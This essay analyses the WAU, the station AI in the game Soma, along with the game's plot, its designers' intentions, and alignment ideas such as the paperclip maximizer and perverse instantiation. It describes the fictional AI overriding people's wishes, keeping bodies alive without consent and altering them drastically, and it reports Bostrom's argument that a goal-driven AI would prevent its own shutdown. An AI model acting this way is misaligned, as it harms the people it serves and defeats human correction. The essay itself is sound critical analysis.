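# Soma's WAU: a video game about a machine told to preserve humanity

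## The game, the station and the machine

Soma is a science-fiction horror game by the Swedish studio Frictional Games. It takes place in 2104 on PATHOS-II, a group of sites on the floor of the North Atlantic, sixteen months after a comet killed everything on the Earth's surface. An artificial intelligence, the WAU (Warden Unit), runs the station. It tries to keep humanity going with the means it has, by sustaining bodies that should have died and running copies of the crew's minds in machines. The player has to judge whether any of this preserves what people would have wanted preserved. Explaining the WAU gives away the whole plot, including both endings, so readers who plan to play the game may want to stop here.

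The game came out on 22 September 2015 for PC and PlayStation 4. It sold a little over 450,000 copies in its first year, according to Frictional Games's *SOMA – One Year Later*. By March 2021, the PC version alone had passed one million (Frictional Games, 2021).

The player sees the game through the eyes of Simon Jarrett, who has no weapon and can only hide from the monsters, distract them or run. The chases matter less than in most horror games. Frictional Games called them "a non-core part of the experience", and in 2017 the studio added a mode in which the monsters cannot kill the player. Thomas Grip, the director, explained in the PlayStation Blog's *Soma Brings Chilling Sci-fi to PS4 Today* that he wanted players to take part in philosophical thought experiments.

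Much of the story is in computer terminals, emails and audio recordings that the player can miss. TheGamer points out that how much players learn depends on how thoroughly they search each area. Two people can therefore finish the game with quite different ideas of what the WAU is. The player also makes several choices about who lives, and one about whether to destroy the WAU. None of these choices changes the ending. TV Tropes, a fan-written catalogue of storytelling devices, notes this about the WAU decision.

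Fans have collected the scattered documents in the SOMA Wiki, which players edit, and in *Timeline of events in SOMA*, a chronology by the Reddit user elaine_benes (2015). The timeline quotes many of the game's logs with their dates and usually marks guesses with "likely" or "presumably". The wiki's editors more often state their guesses as fact. The dates also need checking, because both sources date Simon's waking on the station to 9 May 2104, but a footnote in the wiki's article on the WAU gives 9 March. May fits better because the launch that ends the game is on 11 May, and the plot doesn't include a two-month gap.

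### The plot in order

In 2015 Simon survives a car crash that kills his friend Ashley Hall and leaves him with brain damage. On 2 May he lets a researcher, David Munshi, scan his brain so that Munshi can test treatments on a simulated copy. Simon dies a month later, after agreeing to let Munshi keep the scan for research. The player learns of his death only much later. On screen, there is a flash as Simon sits in Munshi's chair, and then he is in a dark, leaking power plant at the bottom of the sea.

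The plant is Upsilon, one of the sites of PATHOS-II. Black growths cover its walls, and some of its robots believe they are human. Simon reaches a woman named Catherine Chun over the radio, and she directs him to another site, Lambda. There he finds that Catherine is a brain scan running in a robot. She tells him that he is a scan as well, running on a chip in the corpse of an engineer named Imogen Reed, and that the man he remembers being has been dead for 89 years.

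The living Catherine had designed the ARK, a satellite that holds a simulated world for copies of the crew. In December 2103 she and four colleagues took it down to the launch site, where they quarrelled over whether it would survive the launch. One of them, Ian Pedersen, struck her on the head and killed her. The others retreated with the ARK and ran out of food. Catherine's copy wants to launch the ARK, and Simon agrees to help.

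They first try to take a submarine at Theta, but the WAU has put a human scan into it, and the vessel tears itself loose in panic. The remaining way down is a lift, the Climber. Simon's body would not survive the pressure, so at Omicron Catherine copies him into a second corpse inside a deep-sea suit. He wakes in the suit to find his earlier self still alive in the chair, and the player decides whether to kill him or leave him to wake alone.

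Simon finds the ARK on the abyssal floor in the care of Sarah Lindwall, the last living human, who depends on a life-support machine and asks him to switch it off. Johan Ross is the scientist who oversaw the WAU, which has since rebuilt his body. On the way to the launch site, he leads Simon to the WAU's core and urges him to destroy it. Simon then loads the ARK into the Omega Space Gun, an electromagnetic gun for firing satellites into orbit. He and Catherine copy themselves aboard in the last seconds before launch. The ARK leaves, but Simon is still in his seat. He rages at Catherine until her chip burns out, and the credits roll with him alone in the dark. After the credits, the copied Simon wakes in sunlight on the ARK and finds the copied Catherine waiting.

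The *Timeline of events in SOMA* numbers the four Simons in order. Simon-1 is the man Munshi scanned in 2015. Simon-2 is the copy in Reed's body, Simon-3 the copy in the deep-sea suit and Simon-4 the copy on the ARK. Each copy remembers the previous Simon's life up to the scan.

PATHOS-II began in the 2060s as a thermal mining operation and later turned to launching satellites. The SOMA Wiki lists eight sites in the game, given here roughly in the order Simon reaches them.

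| Site | Its place in the story |
|---|---|
| Upsilon | Geothermal power plant where Simon-2 wakes |
| Lambda | Where Simon meets Catherine |
| Delta | Site where one man, Terry Akers, stayed behind when his crew left |
| Theta | Laboratories, and the refuge to which crews from other sites moved |
| Omicron | Research site on the plateau above the abyss |
| Tau | Quarters on the abyssal floor, where the ARK lies |
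| Alpha | Secret site that houses the WAU's core |
| Phi | Launch site with the Omega Space Gun |

### How the technology works

The WAU acts on the physical world mainly through structure gel, a black, oily substance that conducts electricity and carries signals. According to the SOMA Wiki's *Structure Gel*, a user encodes the gel with instructions for a task, applies it to something broken and supplies power. The gel then repairs the damage and can restart a dead machine. Without power, it works only for a limited time. All the gel on PATHOS-II is linked to the WAU, so the WAU can control any machine that contains it.

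Scientists at Omicron spent much of 2103 finding out what the gel had become, and the *Timeline of events in SOMA* quotes their notes. In March Lisa Cameron found that the gel made simple machinery run better. In anything more complicated, the extra information that the WAU had written into the gel made it behave like a cancer and ruin the host. In May Jacob Halperin applied gel to a dead mouse. The mouse got up, sat apathetically beside a live one for fifteen minutes and then killed it. Half an hour later it stopped moving, and the gel had set solid inside its body. Halperin tried again in July with gel that a colleague had produced without the WAU's instructions, and used electromagnets to keep a weak current running through the animal. The gel stayed soft, and the mouse moved as if sleepwalking, partly under the scientists' control. By December Paula Lansky, also at Omicron, had concluded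 that the gel was fundamentally unchanged and that the problem was "its controller, the WAU". These experiments show that gel and current can make dead tissue move, but Halperin's notes don't establish whether the mouse was alive in any fuller sense.

A brain scan stores a copy of a person's mind and leaves the person unchanged. Catherine's early models of people, built on Munshi's technology, were crude, and she thought of them as "flat". In June 2103, Imogen Reed examined a machine at Theta that the WAU had altered. It surrounded her with an artificial reality and scanned her brain. Catherine took the device apart, named it the Vivarium and found complete copies of human minds inside. She never fully understood the method but could reproduce it, and on 4 July she began scanning the crew for the ARK, starting with herself. The ARK therefore depends on a technique that the WAU developed first.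 Simon's scan is hard to reconcile with this history, because it dates from 2015 and still produces a whole person. A possible explanation is that the early scans held more than Catherine could run, and that her models were compressed, as the SOMA Wiki describes them.

The Vivarium's method used pilot seats, chairs with helmets that workers used to steer robots remotely. The wiki's editors write that soon after the comet, the WAU altered the seats so that they copied the mind of anyone who sat in them. *The Ending of SOMA*, an essay in Tampere University's game magazine, also treats the secret scanning as fact. The game's documents leave this less certain. A report of 19 January 2103 describes how Carl Semken, a worker at Upsilon, felt unusually sick after a session in the seat. Diagnostics found an electromagnetic spike around the helmet but no cause. Five months later, Catherine wrote of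 her theory that the WAU had been stealing scans through the seats for some time.

Her theory fits the dates well. Semken died around the beginning of May 2103, two months before Catherine scanned anyone, yet Simon meets a robot at Upsilon running Semken's mind. Someone or something other than Catherine copied him while he was alive.

A scan needs a cortex chip to run, and the chip can sit in a robot or in a corpse that structure gel keeps working. Leonardo Andrade, a critic writing in *Typebar Magazine*, describes Simon's chip as "jammed into the spinal cord of a beheaded body". A chip can change hosts with its mind intact. Simon pulls Catherine's chip out of her wrecked robot and plugs it into his Omnitool, the handheld device that opens the station's doors, and she carries on talking. Copying a scan to a second chip creates a second person, because the first chip keeps running.

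The crew call a robot that runs a human scan a Mockingbird. Most don't know what they are. Karolina Sawa (2025), in *Fragmented Minds*, writes of their "complete belief in their human identity", even when the body is plainly a machine. The WAU seems to have made Simon-2 in much the same way. A computer log at Upsilon records a scan of "subject Simon Jarrett" starting on 9 May 2104, and the command that completes it contains the letters WAU. The wiki's editors infer from this that the WAU loaded him into Reed's body, and presume that it also put her body in the seat. The compiler of the timeline leaves open whether the WAU put her body there.

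Every crew member also carries a black box, an implant that records what happens around them. Simon can use these implants to play back the last moments of the dead. The implants react to strong electromagnetic activity, and the WAU can overload them. In January 2104 an overload killed nearly everyone at Omicron, and the SOMA Wiki leaves open whether the WAU did this on purpose.

### The WAU before and after the comet

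Carthage Industries, one of the companies behind PATHOS-II, built the WAU to oversee operations across the sites. Its core at Alpha is a sphere of white organic matter, and an operator could alter its biological code with injections from three large needles. The whole crew knew that the WAU existed, but only Johan Ross, Mark Sarang and Julia Dahl, all on Carthage's payroll, knew where it was.

The WAU's spread through the station was company policy. In 2102 Carthage's supervisory board wrote to Sarang that it was "very pleased" with his success "in making the WAU a station-wide presence". The board insisted that Ross be free to "steer and study" the system from Alpha, and it named Dahl as the person to contact if the three needed to "forcefully eliminate any opposition". Some time before the comet, Ross said in an audio log that he had persuaded an engineer to turn off the external control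 systems, which made the WAU "our de facto caretaker", and that it was exceeding expectations.

The comet struck on 12 January 2103. According to the *Timeline of events in SOMA*, Upsilon's communications records show the station losing contact with the offices on land one by one. Contact with New York ended on the evening of the 10th, with London at noon on the 11th, and with the head office in Lisbon just before five the next morning. The last contact with Cádiz came 51 seconds before the estimated impact.

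A few days later Ross made the log entry that most accounts of the WAU rely on. He reported that the system had dropped to a low energy state and was still running climate control and life support, but that it had also been "simplifying the pattern—redefining its protocol".

Ross did not specify what the protocol had been or what it was becoming, and commentators disagree. According to the SOMA Wiki, preserving humanity became the WAU's primary protocol after the impact. According to Tampere University's essay, protecting life was always its primary programming, which it followed blindly. The difference matters to anyone who wants to treat the WAU as a case of a badly written objective, meaning the thing an AI system is built or trained to bring about. If the essay is right, people gave the machine a goal without saying what they meant by it, whereas on the wiki's account a system with many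 ordinary duties reduced them to one after the world it served was gone. Ross's word "redefining" supports the wiki's account. In a later, undated log, however, he wrote that the WAU was trying to save its creators "just like the protocol demands", which suggests that the protocol already included a duty to protect people. The likeliest reading combines the two accounts, with Carthage supplying the duty and the WAU deciding how much else to drop.

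The crew could not agree on what they were seeing either. Over the following months, gel burst through pipes and walls, and deformed fish and robots appeared around the sites. Ross thought the growth was an attempt to help. Claudia Eames, who managed Omicron, wrote in December 2103 that she could not tell whether it was "bad code or a carefully programmed mercy killing". The fan wiki's article on the WAU is also inconsistent. It first says that the WAU bears no malice because it cannot think, but later describes it as "enraged".

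## What the designers wanted the WAU to be

A few days before Soma came out, Thomas Grip wrote about the real-world subjects behind it in *The complex philosophical conundrums fueling PS4 sci-fi horror SOMA* on the PlayStation Blog. One of the article's three parts covers "the dangers of controlling AI", particularly how programmers can get a machine to take human values into account.

Grip wrote that people usually imagine AI as something like HAL, the talking computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which understands what humans want. He thought the difficulty began with much simpler machines. His example was a self-driving car that calculates it can either swerve and spare its passenger or drive off a bridge, killing the passenger but saving four people in a car ahead. A car programmed to save the most lives may kill its own passenger, while one programmed to protect the people inside at all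 costs may plough through pedestrians. Grip then brought up a famous thought experiment in which an AI that values nothing above paper clips turns the whole planet into them.

The car's makers must choose between two things that people value, while the paper-clip machine has no human value built into it. The WAU is closer to the car, and behaves much like one that protects its passengers at all costs, but it has many more ways of protecting them. However, Grip never named the WAU in the article. He introduced AI control as "yet another angle", after sections on how we know that others are conscious and on stroke patients who deny that an arm is paralysed.

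He was more direct after the release, when Patrick Klepek interviewed him for Kotaku Australia. Klepek wrote that the WAU was partly inspired by a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised in his book *Superintelligence*. This is Klepek's statement, not a quotation from Grip, but it fits the paper clips in Grip's own article. The book can't have given Frictional the idea for the game, because it came out in July 2014, about four years into development, but the thought experiment was more than ten years old by then.

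Grip's explanation was that "it's very, very hard to program nuances". A system can seem fine until something happens that its programmers didn't plan for, "like the rest of the world dies". Its directive then "might get a bit weird, even if it's just following stuff". He acted out for Klepek the WAU's reasoning about how to preserve life: "I guess keep all these people breathing and thinking. That's enough!" If people need happiness too, it can "just inject the right drugs into them".

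Grip described a directive that stays the same while the world changes around it, which is closer to Tampere University's account of the WAU's protocol than to the SOMA Wiki's. Before the comet, keeping the crew alive presumably meant providing heat, air and power, with help available from land. Afterwards, no help could come and every death brought the species closer to extinction, so following the same instruction required far more drastic measures.

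Klepek's plot summary is less reliable than his quotations. In his version, the WAU began its efforts after some of the crew had killed themselves, and it stole scans from the ARK to put into robots. The game's dates don't fit this, because Catherine learned her scanning method from a machine that the WAU had already altered.

### The paperclip maximizer

The thought experiment starts with a machine whose only goal is to have as many paper clips as possible. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014) describes the machine first collecting clips, then improving its own algorithms because being smarter would get it more. As its power grows, it buys clips, steals them and perhaps turns the whole Earth into a factory. In an interview that Klepek quotes, Bostrom added that the machine would make sure nobody switched it off, because a shutdown would mean fewer clips. It would also seek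 raw materials, including the atoms in human bodies.

A person would eventually notice that this had become absurd. The machine might notice too, but it would have no reason to stop. According to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an article on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, the machine would never revise its goal, because a different goal would lead to fewer paper clips. The machine needs no malice for this. In Chen's account of Bostrom's view, the danger comes from a powerful agent that lacks common sense.

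Bostrom didn't think that asking for a fixed number of clips would solve the problem. John Danaher, who summarised this part of *Superintelligence* for IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of technology, explains that a machine told to make a million clips can never be completely certain that it has made them. It therefore keeps producing more, or builds an enormous computer to check for obscure ways in which it might have failed. Danaher didn't know what to make of this argument, because it depends on possibilities that seem far-fetched and may or may not become likely once an advanced AI exists. The WAU's case doesn't depend on the argument, because its task has no end point and the people it keeps alive will go on needing it.

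Writers disagree about who invented the paper-clip machine. Chen credits Bostrom, and Klepek credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky mentioned an AI that makes endless paper clips in a message to the Extropians mailing list on 11 March 2003. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) describes one too, and was written for a conference that opened in late July. Authors usually finish such papers months in advance, so the dates don't show who had the idea first. Yudkowsky remembers writing about it earlier still, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find that earlier message.

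The two men also drew different lessons from it. In Bostrom's paper, "a well-meaning team of programmers" makes a big mistake in designing the machine's goals. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky has since said that he had in mind a different failure, in which people give the AI some other goal but its internal processes produce one that looks arbitrary to humans.

Grip's remarks follow Bostrom's version. Ross's log about the WAU "redefining its protocol" would suit Yudkowsky's better if the WAU exchanged one goal for another. But Bostrom argues that a machine with a clear top goal won't rationally replace it, because the replacement would make the original goal harder to achieve. This is a reason to doubt that the WAU changed goals, and it fits the reading in which the WAU kept its duty to protect people and dropped its other duties.

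### Perverse instantiation

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) also considers a goal closer to the WAU's than making paper clips: a programmer wants an AI to promote something people care about, such as happiness. This can go wrong through what he calls perverse instantiation, in which the AI discovers "some way of satisfying the criteria of its final goal" that its programmers never intended (quoted in Wolf-Brenner, *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*). Such a goal is a misspecified objective, meaning an AI can fully meet it through outcomes its authors would reject.

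Danaher goes through Bostrom's main example, in which programmers give an AI the goal of making people smile, expecting it to tell jokes. Instead, it paralyses everyone's facial muscles into a permanent grin, which is more efficient. If the programmers forbade it to manipulate the muscles directly, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they asked for happiness instead of smiles, it could put electrodes into the brain's pleasure centres and leave them on. Each new rule blocks one method but leaves others that nobody has thought of.

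The AI might even understand what the programmers meant. But its goal is to make people happy, and doing what the programmers meant is a separate goal that they didn't give it.

Grip's joke about injecting the right drugs is nearly the same as Bostrom's example of the electrodes, whether or not Grip had it in mind. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom classes the paper clips separately, as infrastructure profusion, where an AI builds a vast amount of equipment to serve a modest goal. Danaher treats this as a special form of perverse instantiation. The WAU does spread gel through the whole station, but people are most disturbed by what it does to the crew, and the smiles are a better model for that. Bostrom came closer still in his 2003 paper, where he warned of a "false utopia" that people might judge desirable although "things essential to human flourishing have been irreversibly lost".

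Wolf-Brenner thinks perverse instantiation is a vague idea because it depends on what the programmers intended. If a vegetarian asks for a sandwich without mentioning their diet and gets ham and cheese, Wolf-Brenner doesn't think the sandwich-maker has violated the vegetarian's intentions. The difficulty remains even when the goal is clear. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that its creators had not expected. They wanted it to win, but they can't have intended that particular move. Wolf-Brenner argues that if every unintended method counts as perverse, then so does much of what people want AI for.

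The sandwich example partly applies to the WAU. If Carthage never told the WAU what sort of life to preserve, the company deserves more of the blame than the machine. The AlphaGo example is less of a problem because people could look at the surprising move afterwards and see that it helped win the game, which was what they wanted. The crew of PATHOS-II couldn't agree on whether the WAU's work was helping them.

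### A benevolent machine that never speaks

The first of Frictional Games' two large changes to the paper-clip story was to the machine's goal. The paper-clip machine kills people as a side effect of pursuing something else, whereas the WAU's goal is for people to exist. Frictional's *SOMA 6 months later* calls the WAU a "(semi-)antagonist" designed "to not be really evil". The studio didn't intend it as a hero either, and was surprised when some players sided with it.

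The other change was to take away the machine's voice. The game has no equivalent of the short speech Grip gave the WAU in the interview. Klepek contrasts the WAU with SHODAN and GLaDOS, the talkative AI villains of *System Shock* and *Portal*, and points out that it "doesn't even talk". Players have to infer its goals from the bodies and machines it has altered, and from logs by people who were also guessing.

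Frictional doesn't seem to have explained this choice, but some of the studio's remarks suggest reasons for it. Grip's article had already set HAL aside as an example of a machine that needs controlling. In *Interview with Thomas Grip* (Litobarski, January 2015), he described "a certain presence in the game that we wanted to feel alien". The team based its look partly on the work of H. R. Giger, the Swiss artist known for fusing bodies with machinery. Grip didn't name the presence, but the description fits the WAU and its growths better than anything else on the station.

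He also told Litobarski that he loved the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft. He liked the vagueness of Lovecraft's invented mythology, which readers glimpse in fragments that contradict one another. A role-playing game based on the stories spoiled it for him by supplying timelines. Ian Thomas, who worked on Soma's scripting and level design, made a similar point in Frictional Games' *Q&A with Frictional writer Ian Thomas*. He said writers should leave gaps for players to fill, because a monster becomes less frightening the more they show of it. He added that there are one or two questions about the story that even the team can't necessarily answer.

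The WAU's silence works well as horror, and it also rules out a remedy Bostrom proposed in 2003. He thought people might not need to define a superintelligence's goal in every detail, because the machine could help them work out what they meant. Nobody on PATHOS-II can ask the WAU for that help. A drawback of the silence is that the game can't show how much the WAU understands. It may know that the crew would object to what it is doing, or it may not understand what an objection is.

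### Consciousness came first

In December 2013, Frictional Games set out five design principles for Soma: everything should be part of the story, the world should stand up to serious scrutiny, the player should be in charge, the designers should trust the player, and the game's themes should emerge through play. Frictional gave "consciousness and the nature of existence" as examples of those themes and did not mention AI control. Before the release, Grip also told PC Gamer that "the major underlying theme of SOMA is consciousness".

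The plot grew from the same interest. Grip told Game Developer that he wanted to make a game out of thought experiments about consciousness he had found in books. Work began with the premise that a character has his brain scanned and ends up somewhere else. Soma wasn't originally a horror game, but the team found that horror made players take the subject seriously. In the description of Grip's talk at the 2016 Game Developers Conference, Frictional Games gave the game's "very specific purpose" as exploring the disturbing side of consciousness, the self and being human. The description doesn't mention AI control.

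Grip said in the talk that early testers had not engaged emotionally with the philosophy, even though most of the material was already in the game. The team therefore added decisions about life and death, such as whether to leave a woman alive or kill her out of mercy. According to Frictional Games, playtests also showed that the game contained too many ideas for people to follow, so the team cut large parts of the story. These included a nuclear war that had killed most of the Earth before the impact, which the team called the "double apocalypse" and decided was too much of a coincidence.

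Soma gives no points or achievements for these decisions, and it never tells players whether they chose well. Grip explained to Game Developer that the choices are meant to make people stop and think. He believed that people protect themselves from troubling things by moving on quickly, and that having to make a decision prevents this. A score would also let players avoid the question, because they could simply accept the game's judgment of their choice. Thomas said that a designer should "ask the question instead of giving the answer".

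Grip wanted players to consider why it should matter if a robot seems to be in pain. He told Game Developer that hurting a person is wrong because the person has a bad experience, and that nobody worries about a metal can because it has none. A player who harms a robot on PATHOS-II has to decide whether it is more like the person or the can.

The WAU supplies the robots, which are the AI story's most useful contribution to the main theme. Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for the harm an AI might do to conscious beings inside its own simulations. Danaher considers it less important than the other failures Bostrom describes. The WAU runs its copies in robots and corpses instead, but this raises the same moral question, which matters more in Soma than whether the machine will take over the world. Whether the WAU has only wasted equipment or has trapped people in ruined bodies without asking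 them depends on whether the copies are conscious.

The monsters have a similar purpose. In PlayStation Blog's *5 ways the creatures in PS4 sci-fi horror SOMA will scare you* (2015), the studio wrote that each one "embodies some part of our themes", which it listed as consciousness, identity and questions about existence. The WAU causes all these cases, so the game doesn't need a separate explanation for each when it puts a robot with human memories near a body that can't die.

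Grip told PC Gamer that the three major inspirations were Philip K. Dick, China Miéville and Greg Egan, because they start with strange ideas and take them as far as they can. Dick's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* includes an android who believes she is human, and Egan's *Permutation City* follows copied people who live in a simulation. Grip didn't mention these books in the interview, but the android resembles the Mockingbirds, and the copied people resemble those in the ARK. He admired how seriously Miéville treats a bizarre premise, and told Litobarski that *The City & the City* was "the most weird, strange premise ever, but it works".

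By September 2015, Grip's list of influences had grown to include Peter Watts and the philosophers of mind Daniel Dennett, David Chalmers, Thomas Metzinger and John Searle, but not Bostrom (Mullen, 2015, *SOMA and the evolution of survival horror in videogames*). Watts may be the most relevant to the WAU, because his novel *Blindsight* imagines aliens that are highly intelligent but not conscious.

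The WAU's main purpose in the design was to create situations in which players must decide whether someone is there. This helps explain why the game contains much more detail about the people the WAU saved than about the instruction it was following. Grip clearly had AI safety in mind when he talked about the WAU. The best evidence for giving the WAU a larger place comes from the same interview, in which he told Mullen that "consciousness, AI and personal identity" were "what the whole game is about". But "AI" here could mean the robots' minds as easily as the control of a powerful machine, and Grip added that consciousness had interested him for almost twenty years and had formed the basis of the game's subjects. Frictional also let players finish the story in the same way whether or not they destroy the WAU, which would be an odd decision if the game were mainly about controlling it.

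## Amy Azzaro and the bodies kept breathing

The first living human Simon meets on PATHOS-II is Amy Azzaro, a technician at Upsilon. He finds her in a maintenance room beside the shuttle track, fused to a stalk that the WAU has grown. Artificial lungs outside her body breathe for her. She can't move, but she is conscious and can talk.

Amy and Carl Semken were the last two crew members working at Upsilon, where they stayed to automate the power plant while everyone else moved to Theta. *SOMA Short Stories*, fiction from the game's official website, describes the site in its final weeks, with perhaps a hundred rogue robots in the corridors, some screaming in the voices of the crew. According to the *Timeline of events in SOMA*, Amy wrote to the engineer Heather Wolchezk on 3 May 2103, worried that the robots would interfere with the power systems. Wolchezk suggested sealing off each sector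 as they left it. The next afternoon Carl told Theta that they would leave in a few hours.

Amy made the next call alone, saying that "everything went to hell", that Carl was dead and that she was heading for the backup shuttle. A robot had killed him in front of her, and according to TV Tropes, she destroyed it with an electric shock. The timeline's compiler believes that she was then badly injured, or died, while trying to restore power to the shuttle, and that the WAU has presumably kept her alive since. By the time Simon arrives, she has been there for about a year.

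Upsilon had no main power for the last 143 days of that year. According to the SOMA Wiki, which draws on the companion series *Transmissions*, Imogen Reed shut down the generator in December 2103 to try to kill the WAU. The shutdown also stopped the ventilation, and Reed suffocated. The WAU still worked remarkably well as life support. It kept Amy breathing at the same site, perhaps because it could still draw some power from Alpha.

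### What Amy wants, and what the player can do

The player can speak to Amy up to four times before touching anything. *Why SOMA Matters*, a fan essay, quotes her as saying "Nothing is allowed to die" and takes this as the reason PATHOS-II is hell. If the line is hers, she understands roughly what has happened to her, but Simon can't tell from it whether she wants him to end her life.

Players' accounts differ on whether the WAU's patients want to die. TV Tropes says they are racked with pain but many don't want to die. Peter H. Coffin, commenting on Shamus's 2016 blog post *SOMA EP16*, recalls that people in their original bodies wanted to die, while the revived copies wanted help. Neither cites anything Amy says as evidence.

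Simon needs power for the shuttle, and two cables run from a power box to Azzaro's right. The SOMA Wiki's walkthrough says he must pull out one of them, and it doesn't matter which. He can then talk to her again and, if the player chooses, pull out the other, though this doesn't affect the shuttle.

This probably explains why other accounts disagree about the scene. Ambigaming Corner's *Completely WAU'd* (2021) says that Simon has to unplug Amy to continue, whereas TV Tropes says that the player decides whether she lives. Both can be right if Amy survives losing one cable but not both. In that case, the game forces the player to hurt her but makes killing her optional. Simon benefits from pulling the first cable, so it is hard to call that mercy. He gains nothing from pulling the second, and the player, who doesn't know what Amy wants, has to decide whether it would be kind.

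The WAU also acted without knowing whether Amy wanted its help. That alone doesn't make its first intervention wrong, because a paramedic who finds someone dying doesn't wait for permission either. If the WAU reached Amy while she was bleeding or suffocating, a good doctor would also have tried to give her new lungs. But once a patient can talk, a doctor asks whether to continue. Amy could talk, but the WAU, which never speaks, kept her on the machine for a year without asking her.

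### Bodies that can't answer

The SOMA Wiki says that at Tau, on the abyssal floor, the WAU even reanimated Nicolai Ivashkin and Vic Auclair after they had died. They lie comatose in their beds. Ivashkin had arrived with the ARK, while Auclair belonged to the group already stranded at Tau.

The WAU had helped strand them. In September 2103 Auclair ordered the staff to evacuate to Omicron, but creatures that Ross said the WAU had "facilitated" ambushed them on the way and drove the survivors back. Julia Dahl, who had come down to meet them, heard people dying over the radio and returned without them. She then reported the evacuation as a complete failure, hoping to discourage another attempt so that Ross could continue his work on the WAU undisturbed. As a result, nobody on the plateau knew anyone at Tau was still alive.

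Food ran out. In November a woman named Coetzee went outside to search another building and came back with crumbs. Ross wrote that everyone had known the building was empty, and he thought she had wanted a chance to die without having to kill herself. By the time the ARK team arrived in late December, the survivors were sick and starving. The WAU had done nothing about the hunger, though it could restart the bodies of two men who died there.

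The scientists at Omicron had already seen that a moving body proves little. The first dead mouse that Jacob Halperin revived with gel moved for less than an hour and killed a living mouse in that time. The second impressed him more, but it behaved like a sleepwalker. Judged only by movement, both experiments were successes. Movement was a proxy measure, a measurable stand-in for what people care about, and a pulse or a breath can mislead in the same way. Two mice are not much evidence about what gel does to a human brain, and Amy shows that a person on the WAU's life support can still think and speak. But the timeline doesn't make clear whether she ever died. If she didn't, the WAU only had to keep her mind going, whereas at Tau it would have had to bring one back, and nothing about the two men in their beds suggests that it did.

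### Sarah Lindwall

The last living human, Sarah Lindwall, is also at Tau. She was a payload technician who brought the ARK down with Catherine, and she has stayed with it since the rest of the team died. Simon finds her almost skeletal and attached to a life-support machine.

Accounts differ on how Sarah came to be connected to the machine. Ambigaming Corner attributes the machine to the WAU, but TV Tropes says she connected herself when she ran out of food. The second version fits her behaviour better, because guarding the ARK gave her a reason to stay alive a little longer. It would also mean she once agreed to the treatment she now wants to stop.

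Sarah asks Simon whether she is the only living person he has met, and he has to tell her she is the last. She gives him the ARK, then asks him to switch off the machine. If he does, she talks calmly about her life as she dies. Shamus called the scene "genuine, intimate, and gut-wrenching". The player can also refuse and leave with the ARK, so Simon gains nothing by killing her.

Sarah's request to die is at least an understandable response to her situation, and only she is entitled to make it. A doctor might hesitate, because Sarah is starving, has been alone, and has just learned that everyone else is dead. People in that state sometimes ask to die and later feel differently. But Sarah has little to wait for. She has no food, no rescuers are left to come, and she has finished the task that kept her there.

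TV Tropes complains, fairly, that the plot never explains why Sarah can't switch the machine off herself. But her dependence on Simon makes the player responsible for whether her wishes count. A player who refuses may mean well, but Sarah will then stay alive, like Amy, because someone else has decided that she should.

### Being alive and having a life

In *The End of Life* (1986), the American philosopher James Rachels distinguished between being alive and having a life. Being alive is biological. A plant is alive, and so is a human body whose heart and lungs work. Having a life is a matter of biography, which includes a person's history, plans, relationships and view of the world. Rachels argued that the rule against killing should protect lives in this second sense. Being alive matters to people because they can't have a life without it.

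Rachels asked readers to imagine choosing between dying today and falling into a dreamless coma today, then dying ten years later without ever waking. Someone might dislike the coma because it seems undignified. Apart from that, he thought neither option was better, because the person's life would end today in either case.

Ivashkin and Auclair's cases are close to this example. Unless they are dreaming, as the sleepers at Theta are, the WAU has given them extra time that they can't experience. It hasn't harmed them much, since they don't know about it. If the WAU counts them among the people it has saved, it does so only because their bodies are alive.

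Amy is harder to classify. Ambigaming Corner makes nearly the same distinction as Rachels and concludes that the WAU settled for "existing". Its author once worked with people with profound disabilities, some in constant pain, who as far as anyone could tell were unaware of anything beyond immediate sensations. That job made the author wonder when living turns into merely existing. But Amy is aware of much more. She can hold a conversation and, if the fan essay quotes her correctly, describe the rule that keeps her there. By Rachels's distinction, she still has a life, though it has become a terrible one.

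*SOMA Short Stories* includes a conversation that helps describe what Amy has lost. A journalist asks the elderly David Munshi whether anything could be "good enough" as a human being. Munshi has been arguing that a person is a mind and a body together, living in a particular time and place. The journalist replies that some of what is worth preserving arises between people rather than inside any one person. They are discussing copied minds, but the point also applies to Amy, because the WAU saved her body and apparently her mind but left her in a room with nobody to talk to.

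Sarah has a life by any reasonable reading of Rachels, although her body may be in a worse state than Amy's. She has a purpose and memories she enjoys, and she knows how she wants things to end. The distinction therefore can't by itself explain why switching off her machine would be right. If having a life were always a reason to go on living, it would count against granting her request. Rachels defended voluntary euthanasia because he thought a life mattered to the person living it, and that person could judge that it should end. His distinction helps to show whether there is still someone to ask. At Tau, Simon can ask Sarah, but asking the men in the beds would be pointless.

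### If every life has the same worth

Many people reject the idea that a life can lose its worth when its quality falls. Their best argument is that healthy people imagine how they would feel in a damaged body and assume that the person in it feels the same. They may be badly wrong, and the people with the most to lose from this mistake often can't correct it. If human life has equal worth in every condition, nobody has to prove that theirs is good enough to deserve protection. Death also can't be undone, whereas a person who stays alive may recover or come to value a life that once seemed unbearable.

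Simon finds Amy horrifying and needs the electricity that keeps her breathing. Ambigaming Corner says that he dismisses the unplugging as necessary, or even a mercy, although she might have disagreed. A rule against killing people because their lives look bad would protect her from this kind of reasoning. It gives the player a strong reason to leave the second cable alone unless Amy clearly asks to be unplugged.

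It doesn't justify what the WAU did to her. The legal scholar John Keown's *Restoring Moral and Intellectual Shape to the Law after Bland* (1997) separated the belief that life is sacred from what he called vitalism, the belief that people must preserve life at any cost. Someone who holds the first view can oppose all intentional killing and still let a patient refuse a treatment that is useless or too burdensome. The WAU behaves like a vitalist. The argument about bad judges also applies to the WAU, because it had no better access to Amy's wishes than Simon did and imposed a far more drastic treatment.

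Sarah's case divides people who believe in the equal worth of life. Some would see switching off the machine as ending a burdensome treatment, and others would see it as killing, since both she and Simon intend her to die. Rachels replies that a life has its value for the person living it, so overruling Sarah wouldn't protect that value. Someone could still object that it also matters to the world whether any living humans are left. This objection has more force here than it would in a hospital, because Sarah is the only one. But she can't continue the species alone. Keeping her on the machine would delay its extinction until her body failed, and she would have to endure the extra time.

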